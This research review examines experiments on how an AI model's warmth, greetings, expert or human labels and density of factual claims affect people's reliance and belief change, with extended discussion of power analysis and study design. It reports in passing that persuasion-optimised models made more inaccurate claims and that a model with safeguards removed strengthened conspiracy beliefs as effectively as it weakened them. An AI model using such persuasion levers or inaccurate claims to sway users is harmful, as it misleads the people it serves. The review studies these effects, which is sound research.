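| Cognitive empathy | +0.32 | +0.80 |

Making the assistant seem more competent raised its perceived warmth more than making it seem warmer raised its perceived competence. Perhaps people see the effort to answer properly as kindness. Sharing the user's feelings came closest to changing warmth alone, while showing an understanding of the user's point of view raised perceived competence more than warmth. Because these two kinds of empathy had different effects, "add empathy" is too vague an instruction for an experiment like this.

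These instructions didn't keep the answers the same, either. A chatbot told to be minimally competent may give worse answers, and people rated the maximally competent one about three points more useful. The competence results therefore can't separate the effect of seeming capable from the effect of being capable.

Even a small spillover from warmth to perceived competence can mislead researchers. Suppose warmth has no effect on persuasion, but each extra point of perceived competence changes beliefs by 2 points on the 0 to 100 scale. A warmth instruction that raises perceived competence by 0.40 points would still change beliefs by 0.8 points, and a researcher who ignored the spillover would credit this to warmth. Spillover can also produce a false interaction. If a greeting makes only the unlabelled assistant seem more capable, the greeting and the label will seem to partly cancel each other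 out.

Researchers can first try out several greetings and labels on a separate group and keep the ones that mostly change the intended impression. This works better than adjusting the results afterwards for each person's competence rating, because being persuaded may itself lead people to rate the assistant as more competent.

### Rel-A.I.: greetings in a trivia game

*REL-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest test of what a greeting does when nothing else changes. People played a trivia game with an AI agent. The player saw a question, such as "What is the capital of Estonia?", and the start of the agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...", but never the answer. The player chose whether to rely on the agent or look the answer up later. Relying on a right answer gained points, relying on a wrong one lost points, and looking it up scored zero. The points did not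 affect anyone's pay.

With the answer hidden, players couldn't check it against what they already knew and had to judge the agent by its wording and by how hard the question seemed. The game therefore measured reliance, not persuasion, since players couldn't come to believe an answer they hadn't seen.

In the greeting experiment, 50 people each played 30 rounds with a control agent and 30 with an agent that opened half its replies with a greeting. Both agents used the same mix of certain, fairly certain and uncertain phrases, which Zhou and colleagues took from real language models' output. Afterwards, the players rated each agent's warmth, competence and human-likeness from 1 to 5. The table shows how much each greeting changed the results compared with the control agent.

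| Greeting | Warmth | Competence | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm happy to help!" | +49.2% | +7.3% | +2.9% |
| "I'm glad you're interested in geography!" | +44.8% | +15.3% | +2.5% |
| "Thank you for the question!" | +33.8% | +10.4% | +1.1% |
| "I'm here to help." | +25.5% | +2.8% | +0.1% (not significant) |
| "I can assist you with that." | +12.7% | +4.8% | +1.7% |
| **Average** | **+33.2%** | **+8.1%** | **+1.7%** |

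The greetings made the agent seem much warmer and slightly more competent, but they barely changed what people did in the game, even though players had little else to base their decisions on.

Perceived competence was the best predictor of which players relied more on the greeting agent. It explained 33% of the variation in reliance, compared with 7% for warmth and 6% for human-likeness. All three ratings and the player's identity together explained only 34%, so the other ratings added almost nothing beyond competence. Warmth may therefore have worked mainly by making the agent seem more capable, as with Chaiken's likeable administrator. The results for individual greetings fit this explanation less well. "Thank you for the question!" raised perceived competence more than "I'm happy to help!" did, but raised reliance less than half as much, though with only five greetings this could be chance.

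#### The 30% difference

The best-known figure from this research is much larger. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2025) write in the published abstract that polite openings make people see a model as more competent and "in turn, rely 30% more" on it. In the 2024 results, the 30% does not come from comparing responses with and without a polite opening, though the abstract's wording suggests it does.

Zhou and colleagues grouped the players by how competent each player thought the greeting agent was compared with the control agent. Reliance differed by 30% between these groups. But all the players met the same greeting agent, so the greeting can't explain why some relied on that agent more than others did.

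Suppose a third of the players thought the greeting agent less competent than the control and relied on it 14% less. Another third saw little difference and relied on it 3% more, and the rest thought it more competent and relied on it 16% more. The gap between the top and bottom groups is 30%, but the average effect of the greeting is only 1.7%. (These group figures are invented, but they show how both results can be true.)

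The 30% is therefore a correlation between what people thought of the agent and how they treated it. Thinking an agent competent may well make people rely on it, but the players gave their ratings after the game, so someone who had relied on the agent might have rated it highly to be consistent with that choice. A developer who wants to know what adding "I'm happy to help!" will do should use the smaller figure.

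#### Confidence and subject

Two further experiments, each with 50 new players, show how much more the other wording mattered. In one, people played with two agents. One always sounded certain or fairly certain, and the other fairly certain or uncertain. Players never saw an answer from either agent, but they rated the confident one's competence at 3.35 out of 5 and the hesitant one's at 2.45. They relied on the confident agent about 95% of the time when it used its most certain phrases, and on the hesitant agent about 10% of the time when it used its least certain ones.

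Players also relied on "I'm pretty sure it's..." 20% more often when it came from the hesitant agent than from the confident one. Presumably they judged the phrase against how certain each agent usually sounded. People may therefore rely less on an expert-sounding assistant's moderately confident answers than on those of a more hesitant one.

The other experiment varied the subject. People relied on answers with the most certain phrases 90% of the time for mathematics and 83% for law, perhaps because they expect computers to be good at arithmetic. All four versions of an assistant should therefore answer questions on the same subjects.

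### Default warmth, ceilings and manipulation checks

Today's assistants are friendly even without an added greeting. In *The Decision to Verify*, people rated the warm chatbot 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78, above the midpoint of 4. The neutral assistants in the Harborview experiment scored 4.49. Both experiments changed people's impressions, but they compared a fairly warm assistant with a warmer one.

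People may also expect AI to be friendly before they use a particular assistant. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked about 12,000 Americans to complete the phrase "AI is like..." and used language models to score how warm and competent their comparisons were. Respondents generally described AI as both warm and competent, and the warmth score rose by 41% between May 2023 and August 2024.

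A high starting level of warmth matters because most of the gain in trust seems to come from the first increase. When Kadambi and colleagues raised warmth from minimal to medium, trust rose by 0.54 points. Raising it from medium to maximal added only 0.06. If an ordinary assistant already resembles the medium version, a test that makes it warmer may find almost no effect, even though making it colder would have a large one.

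Adding a third, deliberately cold version would show whether this has happened. But comparing only the cold and warm versions would not show whether friendliness persuades people, because they might just be reacting against rudeness.

Ceilings on the belief scale can be a more serious problem because they can create a false interaction. Suppose everyone starts at 90 out of 100. The plain, warm and expert versions of the earlier example could still raise belief by 6, 8 and 9 points, to 96, 98 and 99. If the effects add, the version with both features should raise it by 11, but belief can rise only 10 points before reaching 100. The interaction therefore comes out as −1 even though neither feature weakens the other. Researchers can avoid this problem by using claims that people start out unsure about.

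A manipulation check tests whether participants noticed the intended difference. Every participant should rate the assistant on both warmth and expertise. Warmth ratings should differ between the warm and plain versions but not between the expert and non-expert ones, and the reverse should hold for expertise. The ratings should come after the belief questions, because asking how friendly an assistant was could make people suspicious of its friendliness.

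*Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025), a study of assistants that use African American English or queer slang, used a strict check. Participants passed only if they answered "Definitely" for the assistant that used the slang or dialect and "Not at all" for the standard one. Dropping people who fail a check like this is risky because those who miss the warmth in a warm version may differ from those who wrongly see it in a plain one, so the remaining groups may no longer be comparable. It is safer to keep everyone in the main analysis and use the check to judge how well the versions worked.

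### How many people the test needs

People vary widely in how far they change their minds, so small average effects are hard to detect. Suppose a researcher divides N people equally among the four versions, and belief change has a standard deviation (σ) of 20 points among people who use the same version. The standard error, the usual measure of how far chance alone could throw off a result, is σ/√n for the average of n people.

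The main effect of warmth is the average difference between the two warm versions and the two plain ones. Each side of this comparison has N/2 people, so its standard error is:

√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

The interaction combines four separate averages, each from only N/4 people. Their errors build up whether the researcher adds the averages or subtracts them:

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The interaction therefore has twice the standard error of the main effect. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of N, so halving it takes four times as many people.

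Researchers often aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result if the effect is real. An estimate usually counts as significant when it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For four estimates in five to clear that bar, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 in total. For a true effect of 2 points, that gives:

- **Main effect:** 2 = 2.8 × 40/√N, so √N = 56 and N is about 3,100.
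- **Interaction:** 2 = 2.8 × 80/√N, so √N = 112 and N is about 12,500.

That comparison assumes the two effects are the same size. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, argues that it is more reasonable to start by assuming the interaction is half the size of the main effect. Detecting an effect half as large requires halving the standard error, which multiplies the required sample by another four. Detecting a 1-point interaction would therefore take about 50,000 people, 16 times as many as detecting the 2-point main effect.

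Sommet and colleagues (2023) stress in *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* that the number depends on the shape of the interaction, so sixteen is not a fixed rule. The rows below show how much the number varies in the running example. They differ only in the effect of the version with both features.

| Change with both features | Average effect of warmth | Interaction | People needed for warmth | People needed for interaction |
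|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points (strengthening) | 3.5 | +3 | 1,000 | 5,600 |
| 11 points (adding) | 2 | 0 | 3,100 | nothing to detect |
| 9 points (partly cancelling) | 1 | −2 | 12,500 | 12,500 |

In the last row, the average effect of warmth is as hard to find as the interaction.

A study that is too small can exaggerate an interaction as well as miss it. Suppose a researcher recruits 3,100 people and the true interaction is 1 point. Gelman's calculation gives only a 10% chance of a significant result. The estimates that do reach significance average about 3.4 points, more than three times the true value, because only an exaggerated estimate can be significant in a study of this size. If journals mostly publish significant results, readers will overestimate how strongly warmth and expertise combine.

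The methods blog Data Colada describes another common mistake, which is to claim an interaction because one effect is significant and the other isn't. If the effect of warmth is significant for the expert assistant (p = .04) but not for the other one (p = .08), the two effects may still be almost identical. The researcher has to test the difference between the two effects.

The Harborview experiment, with 407 people, had 80% power only for interactions of about 13 points or more on its 100-point confidence scale, and the interaction it found was about 11 points. Its standard error implies a standard deviation closer to 24 points than 20. At 24 points, detecting the 2-point interaction would take about 18,000 people, rather than the 12,500 needed at 20.

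Having each person use several versions, as in Rel-A.I., can bring these numbers down because differences between people then matter less. But someone who uses a gushing assistant right after a plain one may guess what the experiment is about.

### Showing that an effect is negligible

If the experiment finds no significant interaction, that alone doesn't show that the effects of warmth and expertise are additive, because a small study will often miss a real interaction.

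Researchers can use an equivalence test to show that an interaction is negligible. They first decide, preferably before seeing the data, how large an interaction would have to be to matter. If anything under 2 points in either direction wouldn't affect the choice of personality, the limits are −2 and +2. They then calculate a 90% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data. If the whole range falls inside the limits, the interaction is negligible by that standard.

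With 3,100 people, the interval extends about 2.35 points either side of the estimate. Even an estimate of zero would fail the test, because the interval would run from −2.35 to +2.35. If the true interaction is zero, the study would need about 13,700 people to have an 80% chance of passing.

The same test can show whether a greeting also changes perceived expertise, and this takes far fewer people because ratings vary less than belief changes do. With a standard deviation of 1.2 on a seven-point scale, about 1,200 people are enough to show that any such effect is under 0.2 points. A researcher can therefore check whether the greeting works as intended before paying for the main experiment.

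## Separating a friendly tone from a better argument

Telling an assistant to be friendlier usually changes what it says as well as how it says it. Suppose the man with the broken washing machine mentions that money is tight. A plain assistant gives him the price of a new pump and the number of years the machine should last. A friendlier one gives the same facts, but also sympathises and adds that a repair would leave him $400 for other bills. If the friendlier assistant moves him further towards repair, the cause could be the sympathy or the extra argument. The friendlier assistant might instead sympathise but leave out how long the machine should last, and the weaker argument could then hide any persuasive effect of warmth.

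A researcher can separate the effect of a friendly tone from the effect of a better argument by giving every version of the AI the same arguments, or by letting each version talk freely and measuring what it said.

### Fixed arguments and free conversation

In the Harborview flood-barrier experiment, Yazan and colleagues wrote the case against the experts in advance and gave it to all four assistants, along with a template of one short answer, three bullet points and a closing sentence. When answers were not tailored to the user, the warm tone lowered persuasion by about 7 points out of 100. The assistants with and without the warm tone made the same case, so a missing argument can't explain the drop.

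Even with a fixed list of arguments, the wording varied. The warm answers were easier to read, and when Yazan and colleagues adjusted for length and readability, the effect of warmth alone was no longer significant. The adjustment may also have removed part of what the warm tone did, so this doesn't show that readability caused the loss of significance.

A test that uses a single prewritten message and changes only the greeting is stricter, but it leaves out the back-and-forth, which accounts for much of an assistant's influence. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, found that a 200-word message from GPT-4o changed political opinions by 6.1 points, while a conversation with the same model changed them by about 9. For GPT-4.5 the figures were 6.9 and 10.5. A single-message test would therefore capture about two thirds of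 the effect. If warmth works by getting people to voice their doubts so that the assistant can answer them, the test would not detect warmth's effect at all.

Another limitation of holding the arguments fixed is that it measures only the effect of a friendlier tone. A developer may want to know the total effect of releasing a friendlier assistant, including the effect of any new arguments it makes.

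Free conversation avoids both problems, but it is then difficult to work out why one version did better, because what an assistant says depends partly on the user. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) had a model rate 4,790 political conversations for ten persuasion strategies. Opinions moved less where the chatbot did more to challenge or rebut the user. Rebuttals may annoy people, but users who were already resisting may also have given the chatbot more to rebut, so Chen and colleagues treat these results as associations.

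### Which instructions persuade

The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025, are the largest free-conversation experiments. They had 76,977 UK participants, some of whom took part more than once. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted about it with one of 19 models for nine minutes on average, and rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues. The model argued for a position the researchers assigned. The effects below are differences from a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

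The researchers also gave each model one of eight instructions at random. The basic instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to tell stories, appeal to the user's moral values or show that other people agreed. The "information" instruction was to provide plenty of facts and evidence. The "deep canvassing" instruction, named after a method campaigners use on doorsteps, was to draw out the user's views and listen before making a case.

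The information instruction worked best, changing opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic instruction, which simply told the model to be persuasive. The next best instruction beat the basic one by about 1.4 points, while deep canvassing and appeals to moral values did significantly worse than the basic one.

Deep canvassing is the nearest thing in the study to a warm manner, but the study never varied warmth by itself, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of making the same arguments in a friendlier tone. Deep canvassing also leaves less room for arguments. The conversations averaged seven turns, and a model that spends the first few asking questions has fewer left to make its case. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that such methods may work less well for an AI than for a person if people see AI as less empathetic.

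To find out why the information instruction worked, the researchers measured information density, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation. GPT-4o counted the claims, and its counts correlated strongly with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample (0.87). Instructions that produced more claims were also more persuasive, and each extra claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to give information and fewer than 10 otherwise.

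On those figures, even a small change in content could hide an effect of warmth. In the running example, warmth alone adds 2 points. If a friendlier assistant also made five fewer claims, and each claim really was worth 0.30 points, it would lose 1.5 of those 2 points.

The estimated effect of each claim is uncertain because Hackenburg and colleagues randomised the instructions, not the number of claims. A model told to give facts may also sound more confident or better organised, and either could account for part of the gain. The estimated correlation between the number of claims and persuasion is 0.77, but with only eight instructions to compare, anything from 0.09 to 0.99 is plausible.

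Another of the study's results suggests that the number of claims is only part of the explanation. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least a dozen possible replies would be most persuasive, and had the assistant send that one. With the openly available Llama models, this added 2.32 points of persuasion but only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, the extra claims would explain about 0.35 points. The rest of the gain must have come from some other difference in the chosen replies. They may have contained more relevant facts or had a more appealing tone, but the study doesn't separate the two.

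#### Accuracy and invented facts

The more persuasive settings were often less accurate. An AI fact-checker rated 62% of the March 2025 GPT-4o's claims as accurate when the model was told to give information, and 78% otherwise. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

This doesn't mean that falsehoods persuade better. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it was 0.73 points less persuasive, a difference that could be chance. That is weak evidence on its own, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the conditions, inaccurate claims also did not predict extra persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The errors look like a by-product of making many claims, perhaps because a model that has to produce 25 of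 them runs out of accurate ones.

False claims don't seem to be less persuasive than true ones. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 2,724 Americans talked with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. A version of the model with its safeguards removed was as good at strengthening belief in the theory as at weakening it.

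### Taking out the rapport or the evidence

A more direct way to find out what matters is to remove one element from a kind of conversation known to persuade people. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) did this with conversations about conspiracy theories. In the first experiment, 1,290 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 summarised the belief in a sentence, and the participant rated it from 0 ("definitely false") to 100 ("definitely true"). They then had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4 and rated the same sentence again.

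This procedure had eight versions. In the standard version, the model tried to persuade people with reasons and evidence, and the average rating fell from 80.5 to 69.6. The table compares this version with the three that changed the model's instructions about what to say. GPT-4o rated the first message of each conversation for evidence and rapport, and the table gives the differences in these ratings from the standard version, in standard deviations.

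| Instruction to the model | Fall in belief | Evidence | Rapport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade (standard) | 10.9 | – | – |
| Inform, don't persuade | 11.6 | −0.17 (not significant) | −1.42 |
| Persuade, but be brief | 13.8 | −0.35 | −1.12 |
| Persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 | −1.90 | −0.03 (not significant) |

The rapport ratings cover behaviors such as validating the participant, finding common ground and being patient. The conversations worked as well as before when rapport fell sharply but most of the evidence remained. Without the evidence, they lost about two thirds of their effect, even though the rapport was still there.

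When told to inform people or to be brief, though, the model dropped the friendly material without being told to be less friendly. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Nieman Lab about a follow-up in which they instructed the chatbot not to build rapport and "it still works just as well", but *Just the Facts* publishes no such instruction. He also guessed that an outright rude chatbot would do worse. The difference between the two kinds of instruction matters because the instruction to inform people also removed the aim of persuading them. If losing the rapport made the model less persuasive and losing that aim made it more persuasive, the two effects could have cancelled out.

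The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest effect of warmth. Each comparison with the standard version could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points. The data are compatible with the version that only informed people being anywhere from 3.7 points less persuasive than the standard version to 4.9 points more persuasive. That range includes the 2-point effect of warmth in the running example. Costello and colleagues can therefore say that rapport is unnecessary for a large effect, but not that it has no effect.

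The result for evidence is much clearer. The instruction banned counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations and any other appeal to reason. The model still told people that the theory was false, but relied on stories, analogies and feelings. For example, it asked someone who doubted the official account of 9/11 to think of the victims and first responders. It made 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. However, Chen and colleagues object to this type of test because forbidding a model to use facts may make it worse at conversation generally. A model that has to argue without giving reasons may sound odd, which could explain some of the lost persuasion.

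Belief still fell by 3.8 points without evidence. (An earlier abstract of the paper called this a null effect.) Warmth may have contributed, but so may the stories or simply hearing an AI say the theory was false. Some of the fall might have happened anyway, because in a second experiment, people who chatted with an AI about cats and dogs, firefighters or the medical system lowered their ratings by 1.4 points.

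A small-talk experiment suggests the opposite. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), people discussed eating habits in a group that included an AI persuader and a second AI playing a fellow listener. When the second AI was persuaded, people changed their attitudes more if the session had begun with an icebreaker. Putting the icebreaker before the argument helps separate the effect of friendliness from that of the argument. But the icebreaker may have worked by making people feel closer to the second AI, whose example they then followed, and an ordinary assistant doesn't come with a second AI.

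### Changing only what people are told about the assistant

A label is easier to isolate than a tone because only the user has to see it. *Just the Facts* tested two such labels. Some people read beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them that their belief was untrue, and others read that they would be debating the AI. Neither notice made a detectable difference. Belief fell by 9.1 points with the persuasion notice, 11.9 with the debate notice, and 10.9 in the standard version.

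These notices are relevant to warmth as perceived intent, because an assistant that announces it wants to change your mind might seem less well-meaning. But the change was mild. Participants in both groups still read that the AI was "neutral and non-judgmental", which probably softened the warning. The comparison is also imprecise, since the warning could have reduced persuasion by as much as 6 points or increased it by more than 2.

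Labels that say who wrote a message also seem to matter little. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin and colleagues, 2025), conspiracy believers' views shifted by a similar amount whether or not they thought they were talking to a human expert, although the experiment varied the tone along with the label.

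What people already think of AI makes some difference to how much it persuades them. Costello and colleagues combined three experiments with 2,594 people who had rated their trust in AI on a seven-point scale before the conversation. Each extra point of trust was associated with 2.1 more points of belief change, yet even people with fairly low trust (one standard deviation below average) moved 10.7 points. The experiments did not assign levels of trust, so people who trust AI may differ in other ways, such as being more open to new evidence. The results roughly match research on human speakers, which predicts that the source will have some influence, but less than the content, when a conversation is full of reasons that a listener can examine.

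### Tests with newer models

Most of the evidence so far comes from GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Experiments published in 2026 with newer models support part of it.

Hackenburg and colleagues compared six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with human persuaders ranging from members of the public to world debating champions. The AI was more persuasive than every group. In one experiment, the researchers made the AI reply about as briefly and slowly as a debater, with around 55 words after a minute and a half instead of 294 words almost at once. It then made 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, and it lost its advantage over debaters who had trained against it.

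That comes closer to randomising information density, because the researchers randomly assigned the limit to conversations. The drop works out at about 0.17 points per claim, less than the 0.30 in the earlier study. Diminishing returns might explain the difference, since the thirtieth fact about a policy probably persuades people less than the fifth. With the limit, people rated the AI's arguments about 12 points weaker on a 100-point scale, but they also felt about 7 points less understood and enjoyed the conversation about 6 points less. Shorter, slower replies apparently made the AI seem less warm as well as less informative, so some of the lost persuasion could be due to reduced warmth.

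Chen and colleagues tested the same information instruction that had done best in the *Science* study and got a different result. In two experiments with 19,145 people in total, models argued about the minimum wage or about university fees for illegal immigrants. The table shows how many percentage points each model added to the share of people who took its side, compared with people who had no such conversation.

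| Model | Told only to persuade | Told to use information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 (first experiment) | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| Grok 4 (second experiment) | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Overall, asking the models for information made no difference. It appeared to help Claude and Grok slightly, but the gains were small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. The GPT models were clearly less persuasive with it. Without the instruction, GPT-5 was unusually likely to urge people to do something, such as calling their state representative, which Chen and colleagues suggest may explain the difference. Opinions tended to change more in conversations with more of this urging, while citing sources and numbers showed almost no association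 with opinion change.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. An instruction to use facts helps only if it improves on what the model would otherwise have done, and a newer model told only to be persuasive may already use plenty of facts. Adding the instruction might then make it drop something else that was working. The difference between a warm assistant and a plain one will therefore probably vary between models, so it makes sense to test the model intended for release.

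The evidence on information is also mainly about beliefs. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that instructing the AI to provide information was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst way to get people to act, for instance by signing a petition. How much people felt they had learned predicted how far their attitudes changed (correlation 0.85) but not what they did.

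### Could dense facts be a cue of expertise?

A long list of facts might persuade people who haven't weighed any of them. Someone who sees an assistant produce 25 figures about housing policy may conclude that it knows the subject and agree with it for that reason. Information density would then persuade partly by making the assistant seem expert. If a test gave every version of the assistant the same dense facts, they would all seem expert, and a "specialist" label would add little.

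Hackenburg and colleagues list this as one of three possible explanations for their results. The others are that each claim adds a little persuasion, and that a longer list is more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. Their data can't distinguish among the three.

They did find that people were bad at spotting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had made things up, and accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion. These results fit either explanation. People may have been responding to the sheer number of claims, but a careful reader who couldn't check a plausible false claim would also be persuaded by it.

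The brief conversations in *Just the Facts* are better evidence against the cue explanation. They contained about a third fewer claims than the standard ones (17.7 instead of 26.2), yet they reduced belief slightly more. If each claim lowered belief by 0.30 points, they should have reduced it by about 2.6 points less, a shortfall outside the range that Costello and colleagues consider plausible. For conspiracy theories, at least, having the right counterevidence may matter more than having a lot of it. The cue explanation could still hold if 18 claims are already enough to make an assistant look like an expert.

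People who changed their minds in that experiment mostly credited the facts and logic, and far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. Their answers are only modest evidence that the arguments persuaded them, because people influenced by a cue may not realise it and may name the facts because that seems a more respectable reason.

How long the change lasts is another clue, since opinions based on cues should fade faster than opinions based on arguments. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI had used far more claims than the human persuaders, yet at least as large a share of its effect remained. This is slight evidence against the cue explanation, though both remaining effects are so small that the shares are very uncertain.

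An experiment could settle the matter by varying the number of facts separately from their relevance. One washing-machine assistant might give four relevant facts, such as the price of the pump and the usual life of the motor. Another might give the same four plus sixteen true but irrelevant ones, such as when the manufacturer was founded and how many models it sells. If the padding makes people more willing to repair the machine, they are treating quantity as a sign of expertise. Yazan and colleagues cite research suggesting that irrelevant details instead weaken the effect of relevant ones.

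Labeling the assistant a "specialist" for half of each group would provide a second check. If dense facts persuade by making the assistant look expert, the label should increase persuasion more for the assistant that gives four facts than for the one that gives twenty. The researcher should also ask everyone how expert the assistant seemed and give them a short quiz on what it said. People who rate it as highly expert and change their minds, but can't recall any of its reasons, were probably persuaded by its apparent expertise.

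## Experiments that varied both tone and expertise

Nobody seems to have published a full 2×2 test of warmth and perceived expertise with belief change as the outcome. The closest experiments each differ from that design. The largest uses an "expert" label and a human-like tone, which isn't quite the same as warmth. The one that directly crosses warmth with competence measures trust instead of belief. Another measures how warmth affects belief, but combines warmth with personal tailoring instead of expertise.

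Small experiments often miss real interactions, so where possible this section gives the smallest interaction that each experiment had an 80% chance of detecting, estimated from its published standard errors or sample size.

### An expert label and a human-like tone

*Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports the largest of these experiments, with 955 people. In total, 506 described a conspiracy theory they believed. The other 449 had none to report, so they described another belief that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. Everyone rated their confidence in the belief from 0 to 100 before and after two rounds of conversation with GPT-4o, which argued against the belief with facts and evidence.

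Boissin and colleagues told half the participants that they were talking to an AI and the other half that they were talking to an "expert". Within each half, they instructed the model either to write like a human in conversation or to keep a neutral style.

Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) gives these falls as 12 and 6 points, but those figures match the percentage falls from the starting level. Confidence fell significantly with every combination of label and tone. Neither the label, the tone, nor any interaction between them made a significant difference (all p > .25).

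The article shows the average for each group only in a chart and gives no estimate of the interaction, but another result allows a rough estimate of how large an interaction the experiment could detect. The gap between conspiracy theories and other beliefs was 5.11 points (95% confidence interval 2.75 to 7.48), which implies a standard error of about 1.2 points for a comparison between two halves of the sample. The standard error for an interaction is twice as large, about 2.4 points, so the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of about 7 points.

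If the p-value is above .25, the estimated interaction must lie within about 2.8 points of zero, and its 95% interval can't extend beyond about 7.5 points in either direction. The same reasoning limits the average effects of the label and the tone to less than about 4 points each. An interaction of +3, as in the running example, would fit these results comfortably.

Boissin and colleagues also report a Bayes factor, which compares how well two models predict the data. A model without any effects of label or tone did about 518,000 times better than one that included them. The model with effects had six extra terms, covering the label, the tone and all the ways they could combine with each other and with the type of belief. Spread evenly, the ratio is only about 9 to 1 against each term. A Bayes factor also depends on the effect size assumed in the model with effects. If that size is much larger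 than 2 or 3 points, the Bayes factor can favor the model without effects even when there is a real interaction of 2 or 3 points.

The experiment also tested warmth only loosely, because a human-like tone can be curt and many warm assistants don't sound human. Its test of expertise was loose too, because most people take "expert" to mean a human expert, so the label changed both how expert and how human the partner seemed. In the expert group, 45% later described their partner in terms that implied a person, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. An AI may also seem knowledgeable without any label, in which case the experiment compared two sources that both seemed to know the subject.

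People did take some notice of the label, as those who thought they were writing to an AI used a slightly narrower vocabulary. More people also dropped out of the expert condition (47.5%) than the AI condition (42.7%), but the result stayed the same when Boissin and colleagues assumed that everyone who left had not changed their belief.

Boissin and colleagues conclude that the facts persuaded people regardless of who seemed to present them. Their results are consistent with this conclusion, but the experiment didn't test it because every version of their AI argued from evidence. Boissin told Dolan that the result doesn't mean "that source effects never matter", only that they weren't limiting persuasion in this setting.

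### A human label without the expertise

A similar experiment found that the label did matter. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had people debate a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a chatbot. They gave the chatbot the same instructions throughout but presented it to some participants as an AI and to others as a human. The researchers expected the AI label to work better, because people might feel less judged by a machine and think it less biased.

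The opposite happened. Belief fell by 7.1 points with the AI label and by about 13 with the human label, a gap of 5.9 points (95% interval 2.6 to 9.2). In a control group, belief rose by 0.8 points.

The supposed human was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, and which one it was made no difference. None of them would have special knowledge of viruses, so their advantage over the AI can't have come from medical expertise. This complicates any test that labels an assistant a human expert, because any gain in persuasiveness may come from people thinking they're talking to a person.

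Participants rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI and less threatening to their freedom and self-image. In a statistical model, the difference in perceived neutrality accounted for 3.9 of the 5.9 points. However, Ballot and colleagues collected these ratings after the debate, and people who have just changed their minds may be inclined to call their partner fair. Still, neutrality is similar to the absence of suspected bias that multiplied the influence of expertise in the used car example. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* provides similar evidence. The heavier of its two treatments lowered people's ratings of how persuasive the AI had been by 0.31 standard deviations, and their general trust in AI chatbots by 0.10.

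Part of the gap may come from excluding some participants. *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs* compares 185 people who had the AI label with 182 who had the human label, after excluding 87 who doubted that their partner was human. People who notice they are talking to a machine may be harder to persuade. If the 87 doubters changed their beliefs by 7.1 points, like the people who knew they were talking to an AI, including them would lower the average for the human label to about 11 points and the gap to about 4. If the doubters didn't change their beliefs at all, the gap would be less than 2.

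This probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement with Boissin and colleagues, who found no effect of the label whether or not they excluded people who had recognised the AI. Ballot and colleagues suggest two other explanations: people may be warier of AI on health than on other subjects, and they may have become warier of it in general by the time of the later experiment. The results also conflict less than they seem to, because an advantage of 3 points for the human label would be compatible with both experiments.

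The findings that Boissin and colleagues cite are just as mixed. In a working paper, Goel and others found that AI-written corrections were more persuasive when people thought a human expert had written them, but Huang and Wang found no consistent advantage for human sources over AI ones in a meta-analysis.

### Warmth and competence, with trust as the outcome

Kadambi and colleagues crossed warmth with competence most directly. Each participant had two exchanges with a Gemini 2.0 chatbot at every combination of the three levels of warmth and competence, then answered questions including "To what extent do you trust this AI?"

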